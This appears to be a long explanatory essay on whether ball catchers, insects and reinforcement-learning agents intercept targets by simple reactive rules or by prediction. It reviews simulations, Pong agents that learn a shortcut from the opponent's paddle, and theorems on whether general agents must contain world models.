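If the only unknown is one coordinate of the ball's position, K is the variance of the prediction divided by the sum of the variances of the prediction and the reading. Suppose the prediction has a variance of 0.2. When the fielder is looking at the ball, the reading also has a variance of 0.2, so K is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5 and the estimate moves halfway from the prediction to the reading. When the fielder is looking 30° away, the reading has a variance of 27, so K is 0.2 / 27.2 and the estimate moves less than 1% of the way.

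The fielder then searches for the sequence of movements that has the lowest cost over the rest of the flight. The cost has four terms:

J = w₀ × (expected distance from the ball at landing)² + w₁ × (uncertainty at landing) + w₂ × (uncertainty added up over the flight) + (effort added up over the flight)

The first two terms are a proxy for the probability of missing the ball. A catch means finishing within 0.5 m of it. The third term encourages the fielder to watch the ball on the way, and the fourth penalizes hard running and fast turns of the gaze. The thesis sets w₀ and w₁ to 1,000 and w₂ to 100.

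The fielder carries out only the first tenth of a second of its plan, then takes a new reading and plans again. To keep the calculation manageable, it assumes that each future reading will be the most likely one, so its policy is only approximately optimal. The researchers represent reaction time by delaying the readings, and the fielder compensates by running its model forward from its latest reading.

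### Obeying rules it doesn't use

Belousov and colleagues first copied the conditions of McLeod, Reed and Dienes's 2006 experiment, in which the ball travelled 15 m in 3 seconds and people started about 6 m from where it landed. The simulated fielder watched the ball the whole way and ran along a slightly curved path, as people do. The tangent of the elevation angle rose at a nearly constant rate, and the bearing angle stayed within a margin of 5°. Generalized OAC's sideways rule and LOT also held, about as precisely as they do for people. All four rules still held when the researchers doubled the distances.

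*Computational elements of natural vision* emphasizes that the fielder never measures or represents any of the angles in these rules. Much of the agreement comes from geometry. The effort term penalizes sprinting and then waiting more than running steadily. Chapman proved that a fielder who runs at a constant speed and arrives with the ball sees tan α rise steadily. If he also runs in a straight line, the direction to the point beneath the ball stays constant. The simulated runs only approximate this because they start from rest and include corrections. In the thesis, Belousov concludes that the heuristics are attributes of a catch and not its cause.

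This weakens the evidence from filmed catches. The fielders whom McLeod and Dienes filmed nearly always ran as OAC predicts, but a fielder who planned each run from a forecast might run the same way. The simulated fielder predicts at every step yet appears to follow a rule, whereas the slant rule in the paddle game made the same moves as a predictor without predicting anything. We therefore can't identify the mechanism from how someone moves in ordinary conditions. The simulation also doesn't show that people plan this way, since a person using OAC would make similar runs with far less calculation.

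### Turning away from the ball

The simulated fielder behaves very differently when it can't reach the ball while watching it. In one scenario, the ball lands about 14 m away, behind the fielder and to one side, after 3 seconds. Under the thesis's limits, a fielder running straight backwards from a standing start covers only about 11 m in that time.

The fielder instead turns its back on the ball and sprints. Once it is close enough, it turns around and watches the ball while running sideways. Its uncertainty about the ball grows while it looks away and shrinks when it looks back. All four heuristics fail on this catch, even in the last moments, when the ball is in view again.

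A reactive rule could be modified to imitate this behavior by having the player judge roughly where the ball is going, run that way, then look again, but the rough judgment would already be a forecast. The simulation resembles Willie Mays's famous catch, although Belousov notes that experiments would have to confirm that players use such strategies. As recently as 2025, *Computational elements of natural vision* proposed using balls that come from behind the player to distinguish between the accounts.

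### Noise and delay

Two ratios determine how much the simulated fielder relies on its forecasts. One is the ratio of system noise (random disturbance of the ball that the model can't predict) to observation noise (error in what the fielder sees). The fielder can look away from the ball when this ratio is low, but should keep watching when it is high, because a forecast for the end of the flight is then little better than a guess.

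The other ratio is reaction time divided by flight time. Belousov and colleagues use a reaction time of about 0.2 seconds. For an outfielder with 3 seconds to reach the ball, the ratio is 0.2 / 3, or about 0.07. A baseball catcher, who crouches behind the batter to receive the pitch, may have only half a second, which gives 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Neither player can respond to anything that happens in the last 0.2 seconds, so the outfielder can use what he sees in the first 93% of the flight, but the catcher can use only the first 60%.

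The thesis describes how the best strategy depends on both ratios:

| | Short delay compared with the flight | Long delay compared with the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable forecasts | predict a moderate way ahead and keep correcting | run on the forecast |
| Unreliable forecasts | steer by current observations | run on a poor forecast and probably miss |

Belousov and colleagues varied noise and delay in the scenario where the ball lands 14 m away, averaging ten trials for each setting. A purely reactive strategy could not succeed there, so when forecasts were poor, the fielder alternated several times between running and looking back. When forecasts were equally poor but the fielder started close enough to watch the ball throughout, it used a purely reactive strategy.

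An outfielder loses almost nothing by using a reactive rule on an ordinary fly ball, because he can watch the ball throughout and has little delay to make up for. The simulated fielder also behaves reactively, but it still runs its model at every step and gives the latest observation more weight than the forecast.

Robot designers face a similar trade-off. *Anticipatory Robot Goalkeeping via Monotone Optimal Stopping* (2026) deals with a robot goalkeeper that must decide when to commit to a save. Watching the ball for longer improves its estimate of where the shot is going but also changes which saves it can still make, so the robot can't choose when to move based only on its confidence in that estimate.

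### Prediction in a small brain

Dragonflies are evidence against the idea that animals with small brains rely on rules because prediction takes too much computation. They catch up to 97% of the prey they pursue, according to the review *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*. Their flight paths resemble several guidance strategies equally well, including ones that keep the direction to the prey constant, so the path alone doesn't reveal the mechanism, as with fielders.

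*Dragonflies on the hunt display complex choreography* (2014) describes how Matteo Mischiati, Huai-Ti Lin, Anthony Leonardo and colleagues put reflective markers on dragonflies' heads, bodies and wings and tracked them with high-speed video. The dragonflies chased either fruit flies or a bead on a pulley. They turned even when the prey's course did not change, to line up their bodies with its flight path and approach from below.

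A dragonfly takes about 50 milliseconds to react when its prey changes course, a tenth of a typical half-second chase. This delay gives it only slightly more reason to predict the prey's movement than an outfielder has to predict the ball's. But each turn of the dragonfly's body would sweep the prey's image across its eyes if its head stayed still relative to its body. Researchers found that the head turned to keep the image centred, too quickly to be reacting to the image's movement. They concluded that the dragonfly predicts how its own movements will affect what it sees, and uses vision to react when the prey does something unexpected.

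This prediction is closer to a world model than a forecast of a ball's flight is, because it concerns the effect of an action. But it covers only the animal's own body over a fraction of a second, and a fixed connection between the commands that turn the body and those that turn the head might be enough to produce it.

There is also evidence of prediction in the dragonfly's brain. *A predictive focus of gain modulation encodes target trajectories in insect vision* (Wiederman, Fabian and colleagues, 2017) describes neurons that become more sensitive just ahead of a moving target and less sensitive elsewhere around it. If the target briefly disappears, the sensitive region spreads forward.

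Dragonflies also use rules. *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception* (Lin and Leonardo, 2017) found that a perched dragonfly checks whether the apparent size and speed of possible prey fall within a certain range, then times its takeoff by predicting when the prey will pass overhead. In flight, it tries to keep the prey directly above it and centred in its gaze, with its body aligned to the prey's course. The prediction helps the dragonfly start in a position where these steering rules will work.

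Other insects may manage with feedback alone. In *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller*, Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the flights of robber flies and killer flies. They showed that the flights can be explained by proportional navigation, a rule that turns the hunter in proportion to how fast the direction to its prey rotates. The flights don't rule out prediction, though, for the same reason that fielders' paths don't.

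### When the model is wrong

The simulated fielder has an advantage over real fielders because its model of the ball is correct apart from random noise. The thesis leaves out air resistance on the grounds that it has only a small effect on a baseball's path. That seems doubtful, given how much air resistance can shorten the flight of a well-hit ball.

*No free lunch in ball catching* (Höfer, Raisch and colleagues, 2018) compared predictive controllers, including the one from Belousov and colleagues, with OAC and some of its variants. It simulated balls launched at 20 to 40 m/s toward fielders who started up to 15 m from the landing point. Without disturbances, the predictive controllers, OAC and its best variants all brought the fielder almost exactly to where the ball landed.

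The predictors did much worse when their models had the wrong air resistance. A fielder that ignores air resistance predicts that the ball will travel farther than it does. Each new observation corrects its estimate of the ball's current position, but its prediction of the remaining flight still ignores air resistance. OAC avoids this error because it doesn't predict the flight.

Random noise had the opposite effect. Even a little noise made OAC do worse, because it calculates acceleration from small differences between readings. At 60 readings per second, independent errors of 0.001 in tan α produce errors of about 0.08 per second in its rate of rise and almost 9 per second squared in its acceleration. For comparison, tan α rose by 0.49 per second for the fielder standing at the landing point in the earlier example.

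Two variants of OAC were more robust. One measures how fast tan α is rising shortly after launch and moves to maintain that rate, and the other compares the current rate with a slightly earlier one. Both use averages to smooth errors, and they coped well with moderate noise. With strong noise they also did badly, while the controller from Belousov and colleagues was barely affected. When the researchers combined the strongest disturbances, both kinds of controller did about equally badly.

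One objection to OAC is that people can't see optical acceleration well enough to use it. Höfer and colleagues say the variants disprove this, since these need only averaged rates. The variants do show that a fielder could manage without perceiving acceleration, but not that people steer this way.

A predictor could instead estimate the air resistance during the flight, but Höfer and colleagues suggest that this might require a lot of computation. The predictor would also have only a single flight to learn the value from, and part of that flight would be over before the estimate was accurate enough to use.

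### When less information helps

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, make a broader argument for simple rules. They argue that a heuristic can be more accurate than a method that uses more information and computation. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*, connect the argument to a standard result in statistics. Leaving aside noise that no method could predict, the average squared error of a prediction is:

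error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the predictions are off on average, and variance is how much they would change if we estimated them from a different sample. Imagine that wind carries every ball 1 m to the left. A fielder who ignores the wind has a bias of 1 m and no variance, so the mean squared error is 1 m². Another fielder estimates the drift by averaging measurements from earlier balls, which are right on average but have a standard deviation of 2 m. After two balls, the variance of the estimate is 4 / 2 = 2 m², so ignoring the wind is better. The two methods are equally good after four balls, and after ten the variance is 0.4 m², so estimating the wind is better.

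A simple rule can beat a more detailed model when data are scarce and noisy, but the advantage disappears as data accumulate. Höfer and colleagues consider the question settled for single decisions, such as classifying an object, but still open for control, where each action affects the situations that follow.

OAC works despite air resistance because the rule responds to changes in how the ball moves in the fielder's view, without estimating what caused them. The benefit doesn't come from accepting a small bias to avoid a large variance. When the readings contain random noise, ignoring the ball's dynamics becomes a weakness, because a predictor can use the dynamics to tell which readings are implausible.

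### Angles or positions

Höfer and colleagues attribute the difference between the two kinds of controller to their inputs. The predictors use positions and velocities in Cartesian coordinates, while OAC uses angles, which a camera can measure without knowing how far away the ball is.

Positions and velocities are enough to predict what an undisturbed ball will do next, but the elevation angle isn't, because different situations can produce the same angle. In the earlier example of a ball that lands 30 m from the bat, a fielder standing at 25 m sees a tan α of 0.65 after one second. A fielder standing at 35 m sees the same value after two seconds. One second later, the first fielder sees 1.96, while the second sees zero because the ball has landed. Höfer and colleagues prove that the rate of rise and the acceleration of tan α are also insufficient on their own.

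Angular inputs make prediction difficult but simplify control. A fielder that uses optical acceleration cancellation (OAC) can apply the same rule throughout the flight, whereas the predictive controllers have to estimate how much time is left and change how strongly they respond as it runs out.

Höfer and colleagues conclude that the choice of representation matters more than whether a controller is optimal or uses a model. This seems right for their simulations, but a fielder who senses angles might still be able to predict. They acknowledge that several angular quantities together might support an approximate forecast, and Aguado and López-Moliner's predictor already works largely from angles.

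Höfer and colleagues also tested whether training could find an angular rule. Their agent had a simulated camera with a single row of 18 pixels and a 180° view. A search program repeatedly varied the agent's policy and favoured versions that finished closer to the ball. Some training flights included air resistance, but none included random noise. The researchers tried nine ways of presenting the images. The agent did best when it received the current change between successive frames and the same measurement from shortly after launch, finishing an average of 0.03 m from the ball.

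This policy chose the same action 89% of the time as a hand-built version of the rule that maintains the initial rate of rise. Its weights also matched the rule's almost perfectly in the part of the image where the ball appeared. The experiment shows that training can produce a control heuristic that nobody programmed in. It doesn't show that training is more likely to produce heuristics than prediction, because the researchers allowed only a fixed linear policy, which can't represent their predictive controllers. The learned rule worked only for balls thrown from one side, since the agent had never seen any thrown from the other.

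## What do agents trained by reward learn when the task is interception?

Before Höfer and colleagues, Rajarshi Das and Sreerupa Das used reinforcement learning in *Catching a Baseball* (1994) to train a neural network to run forward or back under a fly ball. They compared the cues that might help it learn. Early in the flight, the acceleration of tan α, which OAC cancels, was a strong cue to where the ball would land. Later, the ball's perpendicular velocity relative to the fielder was a stronger one. The trained network also handled situations that were not in its training.

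Optical acceleration is therefore useful to a learner that has access to it. But Das and Das supplied it as an input, so their results don't show whether a network would learn to compute it. Höfer and colleagues' agent had to build its rule from an image, but its policy was linear, so it could not have learned to predict.

Researchers have since trained far more flexible networks to intercept moving targets. These networks usually receive positions and speeds instead of a fielder's view, so the results provide little evidence about OAC, but they are relevant to whether training produces anticipation. Only some of the experiments were designed to test for anticipation.

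### Speeding up before the target does

The best test uses a target that changes speed partway through. In *A Neural Active Inference Model of Perceptual-Motor Learning*, Yang, Diaz and colleagues (2022) simulated a task that people had performed in an earlier experiment. The agent travels along a straight line that the target will cross. It controls only its speed, and has to reach the crossing point when the target does. The target starts at 8 to 11 m/s. About three seconds into the trial, it changes to a new speed, which averages 15 m/s but is occasionally lower than the starting speed. People quickly learned to speed up before the change.

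The agent receives four numbers: its own speed and distance from the crossing point, and the target's. At each step it chooses one of six pedal positions. Most of its reward depends on how close its speed is to the one it would need if the target never changed speed:

required speed = own distance / (target's distance / target's speed)

A target 30 m from the crossing point and moving at 10 m/s will arrive in 3 seconds, so an agent 24 m from that point needs to move at 8 m/s to intercept it. At that speed, the two distances shrink in proportion, so the direction from the agent to the target stays constant. The agent therefore earned reward at every step for keeping a constant bearing angle.

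That rule causes problems when the target accelerates. After one second, the target is 20 m away and the agent is 16 m away. If the target then speeds up to 15 m/s, it will arrive in 1.33 seconds, and the agent will need to move at 12 m/s. An agent that had moved at 10 m/s during the first second would be 14 m away and would need only 10.5 m/s.

Yang and colleagues varied the discount factor γ, the weight on later rewards. They measured the agent's speed as the target began to change speed, before there was any change to react to. With γ = 0, the agent was on course to arrive when the target would have arrived if its speed had not changed. With γ = 0.99, the agent was moving faster, on course to arrive between that time and the target's actual average arrival time. The researchers then made the pedal more sluggish, so that each step closed only half the gap between the agent's speed and the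 speed it had selected. The agent now anticipated the target's change in speed more fully, slightly overcompensating for the fastest targets, but it intercepted fewer targets overall.

The agent's early acceleration is convincing evidence of anticipation, because it appeared when later rewards counted and grew when late corrections became harder. But it does not show that the agent chose its speed by forecasting. The network has one output that estimates the value of each pedal position and another that predicts the next observation. The agent uses only the value estimates to choose its action, and Yang and colleagues say these involve no explicit model-based prediction. It learned them from stored experience, in which speeding up early had usually led to more reward.

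The other output does forecast, but only one step ahead and without taking the chosen action as an input, so it falls short of a world model. The agent gets extra reward for exploring when this forecast is wrong, and an agent without this bonus succeeded nearly as often, though less consistently. The two outputs share hidden layers, so learning to forecast may still have helped the agent learn the values.

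Zhao's experiment did not settle whether people who learned to turn before a target changed speed were using a model or a habit. With the agents, we can see how the network selects its actions, and habit is the simpler explanation. The agents also succeeded far more often than people, about 90% of the time compared with 47%. Much of this advantage came from the step-by-step reward, since a standard agent that learned only from the outcome of each trial succeeded 22% of the time.

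### Pursuers that seem to anticipate

An animal that waits where its prey is about to run seems to be predicting the prey's path. In *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning*, Tsutsui, Tanaka and colleagues (2024) found similar behaviour in simulated predators and argued that it doesn't require sophisticated cognition. Their predators and prey are disks in a square area. Each predator has its own network, which receives current positions and velocities and selects a direction in which to accelerate. The network has no model for planning and no mechanism for inferring what the others intend.

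The researchers gave the predators 20% less acceleration than the prey, so that a lone predator rarely caught anything. If two predators hunted independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be:

H₂ = 1 − (1 − H₁)²

where H₁ is the success rate of a lone hunter. With H₁ = 0.1, for example, a pair would succeed 19% of the time. Pairs that shared the reward for a catch did much better than the formula predicts. One predator chased while the other tended to wait on the escape route. The places where the chaser spent its time correlated with the prey's at 0.65, and the other predator's at only 0.01. When each predator earned a reward only for its own catches, both of them chased, and the correlations were 0.83 and 0.78.

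Tsutsui and colleagues then hand-coded predators that switch between a few rules according to which predator is closer to the prey and how far away the prey is. The ambusher chases if it is closer, and otherwise goes to a spot near the top or bottom of the area and waits. These predators hunted much as the trained ones did, so an ambush doesn't require forecasting the prey's path, though the trained networks might still do so. The researchers also took the waiting spots from the trained predators' behaviour, so the rules describe what training found but don't explain why those spots were good. Moving the walls would show whether the trained ambusher goes to a familiar place or works out where the prey will have to run.

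The predators did cope with prey steered by people. Ten people controlled the prey with a joystick, and groups of predators still caught it far more often than lone predators did, although the networks' activations showed that they were in unfamiliar situations. Lone predators sometimes stayed in one place. The simulation also favours reaction over prediction because the predators see where everything is without delay. A long delay was one of the conditions under which Belousov's simulated fielder had to rely on its forecasts.

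Prediction is more useful to agents that have memory and noisy senses. *Dissecting Larval Zebrafish Hunting Using Deep Reinforcement Learning Trained RNN Agents* (Malik, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trained recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, to hunt like young zebrafish. These fish swim in short bursts called bouts, which last 125 milliseconds in the simulation. Each simulated eye covers 163° and detects the nearest object in each of ten sectors. The agent can sense how far away an object is only where the two eyes' views overlap. Turning the eyes inward enlarges the overlap, but the agent loses some reward for doing so, and also for swimming fast or turning sharply.

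The researchers trained ten networks and analysed the one that performed best. In the last six bouts before a capture, each bout roughly halved the angle to the prey and reduced the distance by about 15%, which closely matches real larvae. An agent could halve the angle with a control heuristic, by turning halfway towards where it sees the prey. The prey also wander at random, like the single-celled paramecia that larvae eat, which limits how much forecasting their movement could help.

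Malik and colleagues found that the agent's eyes kept turning inward midway through successful hunts but not failed ones. They take this as support for the idea that the agent represents how likely it is to succeed. But a simple rule that turns the eyes further inward as the prey gets closer would produce the same difference, since successful hunts are the ones in which the prey gets closer. The researchers count a hunt as failed when the prey leaves the agent's detection range, and the eyes turn outward whenever no food is in range and inward when it is. The researchers varied the prey's speed and density and limited the eyes' movement, but none of these changes distinguishes between the two explanations. Hiding the prey for a bout or two would be more informative, because this network has the memory needed to track prey it can't see.

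### A pursuer trained against one opponent

In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) used simulation to train a pursuer drone carrying a net against a second drone that was learning to escape. The evader developed dives, sharp turns and feints, and Gavin and colleagues write that the pursuer "learned to anticipate these manoeuvres". They base this on watching the flights, in which the pursuer learned to turn the face of its net toward the evader and sometimes caught it while tilted by more than 45°.

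The pursuer has no memory and receives its own velocity and orientation, the evader's relative position and velocity, and the distances to the walls and ground. It could still aim ahead of the evader, but a reactive rule such as proportional navigation, which fits the flights of robber flies, can do that too. The researchers compared the pursuer with a version of that rule designed for drones, and with pure pursuit, which flies straight at the evader's current position. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in a catch within 10 seconds, in an arena 40 m square and 14 m high. The "simple evader" follows a formula that pushes it away from the pursuer and the walls.

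| Pursuer | Hovering target | Simple evader | Trained evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure pursuit | 100 | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Proportional navigation | 97.5 | 68.8 | 49.2 |
| Trained pursuer | 20.7 | 34.0 | 66.5 |

The trained pursuer was the best of the three against the evader it had trained with, and by far the worst against a hovering target. It rarely crashed when chasing the hovering target, but in 74% of those trials, time ran out before it caught it. Proportional navigation caught the same target in less than 3 seconds on average.

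Part of the trained pursuer's advantage over the rules also came from learning to avoid the walls, which the rules ignore, rather than from better interception. Against the trained evader, pure pursuit crashed in 73.5% of trials, proportional navigation in 27.1% and the trained pursuer in 17.2%.

Gavin and colleagues attribute the failure on hovering targets to overfitting. Their evader was always trying to escape, so the pursuer probably never encountered a target that stayed still. They add that the pursuer cannot infer that the target is stationary because it has no memory. This is only partly right, because the pursuer observes its own velocity and the target's relative velocity, and can tell from these that the target is still at that instant, though not that it has been still for the past five seconds and will probably stay there.

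The failure could reflect a kind of anticipation, in which the policy aims at where an evader would normally flee and so misses one that stays put. It could also reflect a reactive policy that responds poorly in situations it never trained on. Either way, the policy depends on how one particular opponent behaved. A pursuer trained and tested in a smaller arena, 8 m square and 5 m high, caught 90.7% of hovering targets. The researchers suggest this is because its evader had less room and so was more often nearly stationary during training.

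### The wrong paddle

Agents that play *Pong* depend on their opponent in a more surprising way. In the Atari version, each player moves a paddle up and down at one side of the screen to return a ball, and scores a point when the other player misses. The first to 21 points wins. Researchers report the agent's points minus its opponent's, so results range from −21 to 21. Agents trained by reward score close to 21, and it seemed obvious that they did so by tracking the ball.

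*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia et al., 2024) reports that an agent trained to play *Pong* compared the height of its own paddle with that of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball. The researchers found this by building agents whose decisions people can read. These agents receive a list of the objects on the screen, compute quantities such as the distance between two of them, and select an action. The researchers then convert the trained network into a decision tree, which shows the steps that led to each move.

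This works because the game's programmers made the opponent follow the ball. It moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below. Delfosse and colleagues recorded both heights over 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 0.996. To see how little an agent loses by using the paddle instead, suppose the ball's height is spread evenly over a range of 156 pixels, which has a standard deviation of 45 pixels. An estimate based on the opponent's paddle would typically be off by:

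45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels

The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an error of 4 pixels rarely matters. The opponent's paddle may even be easier to use than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen.

The researchers then hid the opponent but kept it playing. The readable agents' scores collapsed to the level of random play, about −20.7, as did those of ordinary deep networks that learn from the screen image. This was unexpected because importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's output, had marked the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the networks were using the ball sensibly. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the failure with an agent that had reached the maximum score. With the opponent hidden, the agent moves its paddle down and misses a ball it would otherwise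 have returned.

Hiding the opponent also produces an image that the network has never seen, which might disrupt it for other reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports a better test, in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving whenever the ball is heading toward the agent. The ball flies as before, so the agent's job is no harder. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the normal game. The table gives the agents' average scores, labelled by training algorithm, and those of people who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes.

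| Player | Normal opponent | Opponent that stops |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 |

A score of −15 means losing 21 to 6. An agent that used to win nearly every point now loses most of them because its opponent stands still at times when it used to move. The change did not make the game harder for people, whose scores improved slightly. They are a weak comparison for skill, though, because they played badly in both versions and their scores had little room to fall.

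IMPALA's small drop is within the margin of error. These agents used a more complex network and a different training method from most of the others, and Blüml and colleagues can only guess which difference helped. The IMPALA agents were also weaker in the normal game, but that can't be the whole explanation, because C51 was weaker still and its performance collapsed. Rewarding an agent for winning at *Pong* therefore doesn't always produce the shortcut.

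The case that the readable agents follow the opponent's paddle is nearly complete. We can see the comparison in the decision tree, and when Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agents, the new agents played well whether or not the opponent was visible. The evidence about the deep networks is less direct, because they might combine both paddles and the ball in a way that fails when the usual alignment disappears. A sharper test would place the opponent's paddle at various heights while keeping the ball's path the same, and check whether the agent's paddle moves to the matching height each time.

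### What keeps a rule working

The opponent in *Pong* uses the "follow the ball" rule from the paddle game. An agent that matches the opponent's height is therefore following the ball indirectly. Its policy is reactive, like OAC.

OAC depends on the geometry of a falling object and a moving observer, which is the same in every ballpark. Matching the opponent's height in *Pong* is a shortcut as well as a control heuristic, because it relies on how Atari's programmers happened to write the opponent. It would fail against a human who waits in the middle of the screen.

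Correcting the shortcut didn't require a world model, because the retrained agents only needed to base their moves on the ball instead of the opponent. Building a world model doesn't automatically remove the problem either, since without interventions a predictor can learn the same accidental correlation as a policy. Dillies and colleagues found this with COMET, a program that tries to recover a game's rules by recording the contents of its memory during play and searching for equations that predict how each value will change. COMET correctly identified the ball's horizontal and vertical speed, but its equation for the opponent's paddle moves the paddle at the ball's vertical speed. The true rule is more complicated, but the simpler equation fits nearly every frame. The researchers suggest having the program change the ball's speed itself and check whether the opponent's movement changes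 directly.

No published study appears to have tested directly whether a flexible agent trained by reward discovers OAC. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that giving their agent distances and speeds may prevent it from exploiting optical relationships such as the bearing angle. The predators and the drone also receive positions and velocities. The simulated zebrafish have a more natural view, but their prey don't fly in arcs.

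The missing experiment would train a recurrent network on a fielder's view of fly balls under normal gravity, then test it under stronger gravity using Aguado and López-Moliner's test. In that test, OAC and prediction give different results for balls that land in front of the fielder.

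## Must a policy that handles many goals contain a world model?

In the interception experiments, researchers examine a trained agent to find out what it has learned. Several theorems instead show what an agent must have learned, given what it can do. An agent that only catches balls needs to have learned very little, but one that can pursue many different goals in one environment, or keep pursuing a single goal as the environment changes, needs to have learned much more.

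### The good regulator theorem

*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) is the best-known result of this kind, but it proves much less than its title suggests. Conant and Ashby considered a regulator that responds to a system's state to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with room temperature. They concluded that any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated", and that making a model is therefore necessary.

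The theorem measures success by the entropy of the outcome, which is lowest when the outcome is always the same. Among the regulators that minimize this entropy, the simplest always respond to a given state with the same action. The "model" is just this mapping from states to actions, which reinforcement learning researchers would call a deterministic policy. The regulator doesn't have to predict anything, or even respond differently to different states.

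Suppose, for example, that every ball lands on column 4, wherever it starts and whichever way it drifts. With the motionless paddle, the outcome never varies, and no policy could be simpler. The paddle is therefore a good regulator and counts as a "model" of the game, even though it never responds to the ball.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper had "the most misleading title and summary" of any mathematics paper Wentworth had seen, and offered a repaired version of the theorem. More recent theorems have stronger conclusions because they assume more about the agent than steady success at one task.

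### Adapting to a changed environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) require the agent to keep doing well when the environment changes. A *causal model* specifies which variables influence which others, and how. Unlike a list of things that tend to occur together, it can predict what will happen if something from outside changes one of the variables.

Suppose a disease causes fever, and a doctor has to decide which patients to treat. A doctor who knows only that the disease and fever go together can do well on an ordinary ward by treating patients who have a fever. But that doctor will miss most of the sick patients on a ward where every patient has taken a drug that lowers fever. A doctor who knows that the disease causes the fever will realize that a normal temperature there is weak evidence that a patient is healthy.

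In Richens and Everitt's setting, the agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision, which yields some utility. The environment can change through *local interventions*, which alter a variable without regard to the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant to it, or through random mixtures of these interventions. The agent is told which change has occurred but can't train under the new conditions. Its *regret* is how far its average utility falls short of the best possible.

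Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all such tasks, if an agent has no regret under any of these changes, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the utility. If the agent has a little regret, the reconstruction is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the regret. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

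The reconstruction works by finding the point where the agent's decision changes. Suppose 30% of patients have the disease, and a doctor who can't examine them scores a point for each sick patient treated and each healthy patient left alone. The best policy is to treat nobody, because most patients are healthy. Now suppose an experimenter gives the disease to a random fraction q of patients and tells the doctor what q is. The fraction who are sick is now q + (1 − q) × 0.3, which passes one half when q is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. An observer who doesn't know the original 30% can calculate it from the value of q at which the doctor starts treating everyone.

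The theorem makes the strong assumption that the agent can cope with every local intervention on every variable. It also assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred. This may seem unrealistic, but Richens and Everitt point out that the information makes the agent's task easier, so an agent that manages without it needs at least as much knowledge. A more important limit for interception is that the agent's decision can't affect the environment. This is true of a diagnosis but not of a fielder's run, which changes where he is and what he sees. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do change their environment.

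### Reading a probability from a choice

*General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal instead. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent always sees which state it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. There is no reward, so the agent receives its goal directly.

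The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal consists of several of these in a fixed order, and the number of sub-goals is its *goal depth*, n. A *composite goal* is a set of alternatives, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. In one of the paper's examples, a cleaning robot has to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. The two possible orders are the alternatives, and each has a depth of 3.

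The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible policy on any goal up to depth n:

agent's chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible chance of success

If the best policy achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate every transition probability in the environment by giving such an agent composite goals and looking at its first action. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens 30% of the time and closes again after each attempt. The observer doesn't know this figure and gives the robot two alternatives. The robot can turn left, then push the door five times and have it open at most k times, or it can turn right, then push the door five times and have it open more than k times. An optimal robot picks the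 likelier alternative, and the observer can tell which one it picked from the direction it turns, which has no effect on the door.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Robot's first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | right |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | left |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | left |

The robot switches from right to left at k = 1. An optimal robot does this only if the door opens between about 13% and 31% of the time, so the observer has learned roughly how often the door opens, without seeing anyone push it. With 25 attempts instead of five, the range is about 4 percentage points wide.

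A robot that isn't optimal may choose the less likely alternative when the two are close. With δ = 0.2, it could turn right at k = 1, because 0.47 is more than 80% of 0.53. But it must turn left at k = 2, because 0.16 is much less than 80% of 0.84. The observer can still estimate the probability, but less precisely.

### How accurate the model must be

The theorem guarantees that the error in each estimated probability is at most:

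√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Each attempt at the door adds two sub-goals, one for reaching and pushing it and one for the result. The opening turn adds one more, so 25 attempts give a depth of 51.

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that succeeds half as often as the best policy reveals a good deal about an event with a probability of 0.5. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. In the last row, the possible error is twice the probability, so the estimate could be zero.

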